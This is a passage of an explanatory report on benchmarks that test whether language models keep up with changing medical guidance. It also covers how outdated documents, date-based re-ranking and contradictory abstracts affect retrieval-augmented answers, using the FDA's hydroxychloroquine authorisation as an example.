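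Even if a tool excludes retracted papers from its search index, a user can still upload one as a PDF. Tay recommends that the tool extract the DOI from the uploaded file, look it up in the retraction records and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the PDF isn't marked as retracted. When a user has a reason to discuss a retracted paper, he suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, add "retracted" to each citation, and that the tool give the model the retraction notice.

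## Models tested on medical advice that has changed

Retraction registers do not list recommendations that newer ones have replaced, so researchers testing whether language models keep up with changing advice have to find the changes themselves. Three groups have done this on a large scale, one by comparing successive versions of systematic reviews and two by comparing successive versions of clinical guidelines.

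### Reviews that changed their conclusions

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) builds its questions from the PubMed abstracts of Cochrane's systematic reviews from 2000 to January 2024. Cochrane updates many of these reviews as new trials appear. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a yes-or-no question and its conclusion into one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. The full dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the conclusion changed for 512 of them. These 512 questions, each with its latest answer and its most recent outdated answer, form a smaller dataset called MedChangeQA.

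In 2011, for instance, Cochrane reviewers wrote that larger trials were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. The answer changed from "not enough information" to "supported". Changes from "not enough information" are the most common kind in the dataset, making up 237 of the 512.

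The researchers put the questions to eight models without giving a date or any documents, then scored the answers against the old conclusions and against the new ones. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "supported", precision is the share of the model's "supported" answers that are right, and recall is the share of truly supported questions that the model labelled "supported". The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across the three answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the scores of the five models that the researchers also tested with the top PubMed search result added to the prompt.

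| Model | Against old answers | Against new answers | Difference | New answers, with one PubMed abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 35.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | not tried |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | not tried |
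| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | not tried |

(The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral, which do not match its own scores.)

Six of the eight models scored higher against the old answers, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The table supports this only weakly, because two models scored higher against the new answers and the average scores against the two sets differ by only 0.3. On questions whose answer had changed, the models did roughly as well as guessing, since picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33 against either set.

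The full dataset gives better evidence. The average score of five models falls as the reviews get newer, and the models score lower on reviews from every year after 2016 than on those from any year before it. The models' training data ended in 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years earlier. The researchers found a likely cause in the training text of OLMo 2, which is public and includes peS2o, the collection Gracia searched for retracted papers. They counted how often each review's title appeared in that text, and the count fell almost steadily with the year of publication, because older reviews have had more time to spread across the web.

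### Guidelines that replaced older guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark of 721 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations that have changed. The source material was 23,195 PubMed Central articles that looked like guidelines. A language model linked guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 series. Models then extracted recommendations that had changed, checked that the old and new versions addressed the same decision, and wrote a question for each change that passed.

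One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. It asks how to diagnose her under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. Under that edition, doctors confirm excess fat with a measurement such as waist circumference and then look for resulting illness, whatever the BMI, so she has obesity. The 2022 edition required a BMI of at least 25, so she would not have been diagnosed with obesity. To test whether models could recall old advice, the researchers changed only the year in the question. The answer options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong alternatives and "I do not know".

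GPT-4.1 correctly answered 71.1% of the questions about current guidelines, and GPT-5 answered 70.7%. The other 12 models scored between 45% and 60%. GPT-4o was near the bottom partly because it chose "I do not know" for 37% of the questions. Each model's accuracy on historical questions was between 25% and 54% of its accuracy on current ones.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older advice during training. Models may also never have learned which advice belonged to which year. In another experiment, the researchers asked five models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew the dates would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the changes and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, which is consistent with two and one out of 55. For 78% of the changes, GPT-5's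 answers followed no consistent pattern from year to year. For another 13%, it accepted the new advice and rejected the old in every year, including years before the new guideline existed.

Accuracy on current guidelines also fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Part of the reason may be that guidelines often adopt ideas already in print. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which a model followed a recommendation published after the model's release. Some of the recommendations had carried over from an earlier edition, and others had appeared in earlier literature. Carry-over doesn't explain the TempoMed-Bench results, because every question there concerns a change, but earlier literature could well have helped the models.

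### What search added

Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to medical search tools through two systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model decide what to look up.

| Model and search system | Correct on current advice | Correct on historical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
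| GPT-5, no search | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved much, and it still got almost half of the historical questions wrong. Guan and colleagues print the search log of one failure, a question about follow-up after treatment for a stomach or bowel tumour. The tools found the right guideline, and the researchers blame conflicting information from other web pages. But the log contains only the guideline's abstract, which does not mention follow-up, and short snippets from web searches, so the model may never have received the recommendation it needed.

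The baseline scores in this table are 7 to 9 points higher than the same models' scores on current advice in the main test. The question-writing prompt always put the current recommendation first and the outdated one second. Guan and colleagues shuffled the options for the main test but do not mention doing so for this one. If the models favoured the first option, that would have raised their scores on current advice and lowered them on historical advice.

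*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, found much better results with search. In July 2026, ten models scored between 84% and 95% with live web search, and all did better than they had without it. The benchmark's developers had expected search to hurt on questions where the easiest answer to find online was superseded or came from another country, but it did not. These figures come from one early version of the benchmark and cover only current policy, so they do not contradict the poor results on historical advice. They do suggest that a capable model with a good search tool can often find the current rule.

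### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Vladika and colleagues report that models do better on older knowledge, while Guan and colleagues report that they do better on current guidelines. The results conflict mostly because they come from different comparisons. Both groups found that, across topics, accuracy falls as the source review or guideline gets newer. Guan and colleagues' finding that models do badly on old advice comes from comparing two guideline editions on the same topic.

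A model that had learned one answer per topic, with no reliable date attached, would produce both results. It would answer better on topics that many documents had discussed for many years. It would give the same answer whether asked what a guideline recommended in 2022 or in 2024.

For advice that had changed, the models in *Facts Fade Fast* showed no clear tendency toward the old or the new, while those in TempoMed-Bench strongly favored the new. Most of this difference must come from the tests rather than the choice of models, because two models evaluated on both showed it too. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the current recommendation in 60% of its TempoMed-Bench answers and the outdated one in 24%, but in MedChangeQA it scored higher against the old answers than the new ones. GPT-4o showed the same reversal.

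| | MedChangeQA | TempoMed-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Conclusions of Cochrane reviews | Recommendations by medical societies |
| Kind of change | Most often from "not enough information" to a firmer answer | From one course of action to another |
| Date in the question | None | Issuing body and year |
| Choices | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Current advice, outdated advice, two wrong alternatives, "I do not know" |
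| Score | Average F1, against old and new answers | Share correct for the year named |

The line between "supported" and "not enough information" depends on how much evidence a reviewer considers enough, so a model that has learned the trials well can still disagree with the reviewer. A TempoMed-Bench question states both recommendations, so the model only has to recognise the right one. The wording can also help, as in a printed question about radiotherapy safety checklists where the current recommendation is the longest and most detailed option. No group has tested the same models on the same changes in both formats, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

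### Recognising a change and applying all of it

Both benchmarks mainly test what models remember. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can apply a revision when given the new evidence. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, reuses the guideline series behind TempoMed-Bench. GPT-5 identified the genuine revisions, extracted the changes from the full texts and rechecked them, leaving 1,709 changed recommendations from 308 guideline updates.

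The researchers tested the models under three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the model received the topic, the old recommendation with its year, and passages from the new guideline with its year, and had to write the updated recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it received the topic and the old recommendation, and in the closed-book condition, only the topic. The results below come from the full-evidence condition, which gave the models the most information.

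GPT-5 marked each answer on three main points. An answer counted as recognising the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and as clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It counted as fully incorporating the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as which patients the advice covers, the dose and how strongly the guideline recommends it.

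The article has no worked example, so this one uses Spanish guidelines on rectal cancer from the TempoMed data it draws on. Some patients' tumours can no longer be found on examination after treatment given before surgery, and doctors can then monitor these patients instead of operating (watch-and-wait). The 2021 guideline did not formally recommend watch-and-wait and reserved it for trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 guideline advises doctors to present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery. The invented answers below show how the three marks can differ.

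| Possible answer | Recognises | Clinically correct | Fully incorporates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve watch-and-wait for trials and selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait is now an option if the tumour has shrunk. | Yes | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait is acceptable after a well-documented complete response. | Yes | Yes | No |
| After a well-documented complete response to treatment before surgery, doctors should present watch-and-wait as an option. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

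The second answer is dangerous because a tumour that has only shrunk is still there. The third would rarely harm anyone, but it omits the instruction to tell patients about the option.

The table shows some of the 14 models that Zeng and colleagues tested. They did most of their detailed analysis on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download.

| Model | Recognises | Clinically correct | Fully incorporates | Gap in points |
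|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, performed best. It recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%, so more than one answer in five left something out or got it wrong. Larger models generally did better on all three measures, but size alone did not reliably narrow the gap between recognising revisions and fully incorporating them. The gap was only 1.5 points smaller in the largest Qwen3 model than in the smallest, a difference that could be chance. Medical training did not close the gap either.

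This does not contradict Gracia's test on European Union law, in which the larger models almost always picked the version in force once it was labelled. Gracia's test required models to choose between two passages, while ChronoEvo required them to write the new recommendation themselves, with all its conditions.

### Which changes leave old advice behind

Qwen3-4B performed worst when a guideline replaced one recommendation with another. It recognised 69 of the 73 replacements (94.5%) but fully incorporated 30 (41.1%). It fully incorporated 54 of the 75 revisions (72.0%) that simply removed a recommendation. The differences in full incorporation across all 12 types of change could have been due to chance.

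An incomplete answer does not usually repeat outdated advice. GPT-5 found outdated content in only 5.9% of the answers, although 41.5% fell short of full incorporation. Most of the failures were therefore omissions or other errors. Old content survived more often in some types of change than in others:

| Type of change | Answers that kept outdated content |
|---|---|
| Strength or certainty of the recommendation | 10.7% |
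| Advice extended to more patients | 10.6% |
| Advice restricted to fewer patients | 9.2% |
| New recommendation added | 3.0% |

The first three types of change in the table, along with changes to procedures, left significantly more old content behind than additions did, even after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for factors such as text length and the years between editions. This is partly because an added recommendation has little or no old advice to carry over. The other types keep most of the old wording and alter a qualifier, which is easy to miss.

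The researchers also tried a stronger prompt, telling Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over conflicting or outdated guidance. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation hardly changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference well within chance. Even with the stronger prompt, the model did not always include every condition in the updated evidence.

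The test itself may have encouraged omissions. The prompt called for a direct and concise recommendation, and the models were less likely to fully incorporate a new recommendation when it was long. The models also worked from extracted passages, while GPT-5 had checked each new recommendation against the guideline text. Some passages may have lacked a detail that the marker looked for.

### How far the scores can be trusted

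Language models wrote most of the questions and marked many of the answers. In *Facts Fade Fast*, a physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 random questions from the full set and found 92% of the assigned answers correct. They checked and corrected all 512 questions in the smaller set by hand. Guan and colleagues relied on a second model to check the changes in TempoMed-Bench. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 did the extraction, the verification and the main marking, so if it consistently misread guidelines, the error could pass through all three steps.

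Two surgeons marked 300 of the ChronoEvo answers without seeing GPT-5's marks. They judged that 277 recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 fully incorporated the revision. The gap between recognising the revision and fully incorporating it was 40.3 percentage points, compared with 34.0 when GPT-5 marked the same answers, so automatic marking probably did not exaggerate the problem. The percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately added 50 answers on types of change such as replacements. Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision, the surgeons judged 61 clinically incorrect and 83 acceptable. They compared each answer with a recommendation that GPT-5 had extracted, so their marking did little to test whether the extraction was right.

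Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of outdated documents that override a model's correct answers, two doctoral students labelled 200 answers on medicine, law, code and policy as current, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 76% of the answers before resolving their disagreements. The study's automatic judge matched the final labels on 92.5%.

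The models tested are another weakness. *Facts Fade Fast* tested models from 2023 to January 2025, and most of those in TempoMed-Bench are small. ChronoEvo includes much stronger ones, but its results on replaced recommendations, leftover advice and prompting come only from Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably make fewer of these errors, but nobody has published which kinds of changed advice it still gets wrong.

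All three benchmarks also treat the latest version as the right answer. In 2014 a Cochrane review found that probiotics prevent a serious bowel disease in premature babies. The 2023 update called for more large trials because the certainty of the evidence was low to moderate, so *Facts Fade Fast* labels the current answer "not enough information". Mistral 24B cited the 2014 review and said that probiotics can reduce the risk. The benchmark counts this as outdated, though a doctor could reasonably call it overconfident. Medical societies' guidelines can also disagree, and official bodies sometimes change their advice without new evidence.

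### Advice that changes within weeks

None of the three groups published separate results for COVID-19, and two of them defined an update in a way that excludes most of the changes to guidelines during the pandemic. Guan and colleagues counted a guideline as an earlier version only if it came from an earlier year. Zeng and colleagues merged same-year guidelines with nearly identical titles. China's seven editions by 4 March 2020 would probably count as one version under these rules, and Australia's 106 updates in two years as two or three. A question about what an organisation advised "in 2020" has no single right answer if its advice changed five times that year.

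The results still suggest that models would remember such advice poorly. Models do best on what many documents have repeated for years, and little is written about a recommendation that stood for three weeks. They also rarely match advice to the right year, so there is little reason to expect them to get the month right. This matters both to a doctor reviewing how a patient was treated in April 2020 and to one treating a patient today. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that frequent, major revisions to infection control during the pandemic made it riskier to follow outdated recommendations.

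A retrieval system can supply the new text, but the ChronoEvo results show that the model may then apply only part of it. Many pandemic changes were of the types that left old advice in the models' answers. The FDA's December 2021 decision on convalescent plasma, for example, restricted the treatment to fewer patients. Shorter intervals between updates may help a little, because Qwen3-4B did better when the new recommendation closely resembled the old one, as it often would in a weekly update. But the benchmark can't test this because it has no intervals shorter than a calendar year.

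If a system stores its own summary of the advice and revises it with each update, errors can accumulate the more often the advice changes. GPT-5.6 Sol fully incorporated 77.9% of revisions. At that rate, if errors are independent and later updates never repair them, the chance that the summary is still complete after five updates is 0.779⁵, or about 29%. At Qwen3-4B's rate of 58.5%, it is about 7%. These figures are pessimistic because real systems would correct some errors. A developer can avoid the accumulation by having the model work from the full text of the current recommendation each time.

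## What an outdated document does to a retrieval system's answer

A retrieval system can give a model new advice that it never learned, but it can also give an outdated document to a model that already knows the current advice. The stale-document study from the previous section, published in September 2026, measured how often the model then gives up its correct answer.

### How the researchers measured it

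The study used 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, called knowledge reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the answer that is correct now, and an older answer that used to be correct. A model answered each question first without any document, then with one outdated document in its prompt. Each document was a single line giving a year and the approach recommended then, so it was much shorter than a real guideline.

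The researchers counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, because an outdated document cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong. Their measure, the poisoning rate, is:

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) × sum over questions *i* in *E* of 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ]

Here *E* is the set of questions that the model got right without a document, and |*E*| is the number of them. The model's answer with the outdated document is *a*ᵢ, and the current answer is *y*ᵢ. The bracket is 1 if the two differ or if the model's answer is too vague to mark as current, and 0 if they match. For example, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B got 51 of the 87 medical questions right on its own. In one version of the test, 39 of those 51 answers were no longer right once it had the outdated document, so its poisoning rate was 39/51, or 76%.

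GPT-4o marked the answers. On the 50 medical answers that people also labelled, it agreed with them on 48.

### How often the old document won

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers tried two headings for the document, with and without an instruction to follow it where it conflicted with what the model already knew. These are the poisoning rates on the medical questions:

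| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| Heading "most current", no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Heading "most current", told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

Under the neutral heading, the instruction to follow the document turned 19 more of each model's correct answers wrong and corrected none of its wrong ones. Developers often include such an instruction to stop a model from inventing facts, so the higher rates may be closer to those in real products. The false label "most current" misled Qwen when used without the instruction, but it made little difference once the instruction was added.

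When the researchers also ran the test with current documents and the instruction to follow them, six open models each gave the current answer to 86 or all 87 of the medical questions. The documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers each model had got wrong alone and made no right answers wrong. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) likewise found that correct documents made six open models more accurate on biomedical questions. Models can clearly use a document, but under the same instruction they also followed most of the outdated ones, so the high scores don't show that they can tell which documents to follow.

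Larger models did no better. With the "most current" heading and the instruction, the medical poisoning rate was 85% for Qwen2.5-72B and 91% for Llama-3.1-70B. All four Qwen and Llama models tested on every subject had their highest poisoning rate in medicine.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. When it was given an outdated document, 74 of those answers (89%) were no longer right. This stress test appears to have used the study's standard prompt, which combines the "most current" heading with the instruction to follow the document. The 89% is therefore comparable with the bottom row of the table, not with the 30% and 37% at the top. GPT-5.5 did better in other subjects, where outdated documents affected 12 of 46 correct answers on law, 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policy, though the last two samples are very small.

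### An authorisation that lasted 79 days

The US emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine shows why a document can't be judged by its date alone. The FDA issued it on 28 March 2020. It covered hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine from the national stockpile, for hospital patients with COVID-19 who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was thin and included the small Marseille study, which was later retracted by the journal that published it.

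The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June 2020 and announced the decision that day in its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*. In its revocation letter, the FDA explained that the suggested doses were unlikely to act against the virus and that a large randomised trial had found no benefit. Other studies had not consistently reproduced the earlier reports that patients cleared the virus faster.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a US hospital may give stockpiled hydroxychloroquine to a newly admitted adult who cannot join a trial. The right answer was yes on 1 May 2020, if the patient weighed enough, and no on 1 July. Patients who had already started the stockpiled drug could still continue in July if their doctor thought it necessary. The drug also remained approved for malaria and lupus, and doctors could prescribe the approved product for other uses. An AI system that told a user in July that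 hydroxychloroquine was "no longer authorised in the United States" would therefore also be wrong.

The March letter gave no end date. The authorisation would last until the FDA revoked it or the government ended the underlying emergency declaration. The copy on the FDA's website is now marked "Revoked", but a copy that an operator downloaded in April 2020 would not be. An FDA question-and-answer sheet still describes in the present tense what the authorisation "allows".

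### Telling the model when a document stops applying

To test whether models can take such dates into account, the researchers used 50 verified changes and asked a question about each as of two dates, one before the change and one after. The old document, the question, the answer options and the instructions stayed the same. For hydroxychloroquine, this would mean showing a model the March letter and asking what the rule was on 1 May and then on 1 July.

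One of the three versions gave the model only the dates of the document and the question. The other two also gave the date the old advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table. In the hydroxychloroquine example, that date would be 15 June 2020, when the authorisation ended.

A model that used the dates properly would choose the old answer before the change and the new answer after it. The researchers measured this with a gap:

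gap = share of old answers while the document was valid − share of old answers after its replacement

If a model chose the old answer in 48 of 50 cases before the change and in 42 of 50 after it, the gap would be 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12. A model that always switched would score 1, and one that ignored the dates would score 0. These are the results with neutral instructions:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
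|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With an explicit end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. With dates alone, the two models switched in only 6 and 7 cases. These low counts do not necessarily show poor reasoning, because a document's age does not show whether anyone has replaced it. A model could determine that only from its memory of the change.

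In the two large models, the researchers also copied the internal representation of the earlier question date into a run that asked about the later date. This moved the model back towards the old answer by about as much as changing the date in the prompt did. Copying the representation of the document's own date had almost no effect. The large models were therefore using the question date to choose an answer. The same internal components also helped them with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

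Asking a model to judge whether a document is out of date worked much less well. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Under a separate prompt to follow the document, it still lost 35 of the 53 answers it had previously got right. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most of the outdated documents "uncertain" and followed many of them anyway.

Stated end dates are the most promising remedy in the study, but the models chose between printed answers instead of writing their own, and the end dates they received were always correct. The small models did not use the dates reliably. Somebody also has to find and store each end date, which is the purpose of the knowledge graphs described later.

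### Re-ranking by relevance and date

A developer can also try to keep the outdated document away from the model. The researchers built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and compared two ways of choosing among them. Ordinary search picked the document closest in meaning to the question. A re-ranker took the four closest documents and scored each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains signs of replacement

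Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the document. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Signs of replacement are phrases indicating that one piece of advice has replaced another.

The table shows how often the model gave an answer other than the current one, before and after re-ranking:

| Subject and model | With correct dates | With no dates |
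|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker improved the results by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four improvements were larger than chance would readily explain. More than half of the answers were still wrong. These rates correspond to whole numbers of answers when calculated over all 87 medical and 100 legal questions, so they seem to include questions the models would have got wrong without any document. They are not directly comparable with the poisoning rates above.

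When documents had no dates, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four subjects, so it did worse than ordinary search. This is because recency adds up to half a point to a document's score, and documents on the same subject seldom differ much in similarity.

Hydroxychloroquine would be difficult for this re-ranker even with perfect dates, because the re-ranker uses only the year and the FDA issued both letters in 2020. The example below uses invented similarities and a collection that runs from 2010 to 2026, so a document from 2020 has a recency of 10/16, or 0.625.

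| Document | Similarity × 0.5 | Recency × 0.5 | Sign of replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation letter, March 2020 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Revocation letter, June 2020 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Article on emergency authorisations, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.79 |

The revocation letter ranks first only because of the extra 0.1. The FDA's current copy of the March letter also contains the word "Revoked". If the software counted that as a sign of replacement, the March letter would score 0.82 and rank first instead. A sign of replacement is useful only if the software can tell which document has been replaced.

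### Why newest first can fail

A new medical document rarely replaces the previous one completely, so a retrieval system cannot rely on the simplest rule, which is to use the newest document.

A newest-first search fails most clearly on questions about the past. A doctor reviewing how a hospital treated a patient on 1 May 2020 needs the March authorisation, but the search would return the revocation. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a system that handles such questions by searching only documents dated on or before the date in question.

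For questions about the present, that system combines similarity with a recency score that halves every 14 days. By default, similarity counts for 70% of the total score and recency for 30%. If the newest document in the collection dated from 22 June 2020, recency would put the revocation letter 0.21 points ahead of the authorisation in the total score. A year after the revocation, both letters would have a recency score of practically zero, so their ranking would depend on similarity alone. With a half-life of one year, recency would still favour the revocation letter at that point, but by only 0.02 points.

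A system may also store the wrong date. One of the methods in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) sorts documents by when the system took them in, so downloading the March letter again today would make it the newest document in the collection. Old facts can also become true again. If a system had permanently discarded "the trial is running" when the WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, it would have been wrong as soon as the arm restarted.

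Language models used as re-rankers add a bias toward newer dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested seven of them by attaching invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average date of the top half became newer by about 4 months for the least affected model and by up to 15 months for the most affected. In some pairs, the date alone reversed the model's choice of the more relevant passage.

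In medicine, a newer study may be weaker than an older one. For example, an observational study of convalescent plasma published after the RECOVERY trial should not outrank that trial. *META-RAG* (2025) describes a re-ranker that scores each article from 1 to 7 by its type and adds at most one point for being recent. A new study of a much weaker type therefore cannot overtake an older strong one. A language model then assesses details such as randomisation and bias.

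*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the software multiplies a quality score by a weight for the study's design. The weight is 1.00 for a meta-analysis and 0.25 for expert opinion.

These weights would deal with the plasma example but not with the other cases in earlier sections. The early plasma meta-analysis that mixed trials with observational studies would get the full weight of 1.00. The Egyptian ivermectin preprint described a randomised trial, so it would score well until somebody recorded its withdrawal. Official decisions don't fit the scale, and software that classed the FDA's revocation letter as expert opinion would rank it lower.

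A newest-first rule would also adopt changes that an official body made without new evidence, a problem that the 2026 US vaccine schedules raise. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), an illness on which guidelines conflict. It instead keeps superseded versions in the collection alongside current ones and checks for conflicts as part of the search, so that it can report a disagreement rather than silently choose one side.

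### Contradictory abstracts about Australian medicines

The stale-document study used one short document at a time. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model receives several real abstracts that may disagree. The researchers asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia, on topics such as dose, side effects and interactions. They took the correct answers from the official patient leaflets. They then searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and kept up to 20 per question, spread across the years and favouring highly cited ones. They found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines.

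A separate classifier compared similar sentences from each pair of abstracts and estimated the probability that one contradicted the other. Each model then answered from five abstracts, chosen in one of three ways: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted them least. The researchers mainly scored the answers by how many words they shared with the leaflet, using a measure called ROUGE-1 that runs from 0 to 1.

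| Model | Best match | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Every model did worst with the most contradictory abstracts. Javadi and colleagues report an average fall of 18.2% from the best-match condition, but the fall calculated from the scores in their table is about 13%.

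Contradiction probably explains only a small part of that fall. Scores also dropped by about 9%, roughly three-quarters as much, with the *least* contradictory abstracts. The most likely cause is that the researchers chose both sets of abstracts without considering how well each one matched the question.

The study provides even less information about the effect of outdated evidence. The researchers never compared old abstracts with new ones directly. The ranking for the best-match condition included what they call a temporal diversity score, but its formula gives more points to newer abstracts, so that condition differed from the others in recency as well as relevance. The study also had no test without retrieval, so the results cannot show whether the abstracts helped at all. Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness because a model could give the right dose in different words from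 the leaflet.

Choosing only recent abstracts, as a newest-first rule does, would not have avoided disagreement. The share of abstracts with high contradiction scores rose steadily from the early 2000s and was about half or more among those published from 2010 onwards.

### When retrieval helped and when it did harm

The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, compared models with and without retrieval on a broad range of medical questions, not just those whose answers had changed. The researchers divided the expert answers to 200 questions into 1,924 essential facts, such as a diagnosis or a necessary test. Nine medical students checked which facts the search results contained and which passages the models cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

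The top 16 passages together contained only 40.7% of the essential facts. When the search missed a fact, the models were more likely to leave it out than they were without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B included 46.7% of such facts without retrieval and 39.4% with it. Irrelevant passages also introduced errors. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

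They then compared ordinary RAG with their improved version, which rewords searches and filters passages, on exam questions and 1,278 clinical cases from the medical journal JAMA. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Exam questions, ordinary RAG | Exam questions, improved RAG | JAMA cases, ordinary RAG | JAMA cases, improved RAG |
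|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

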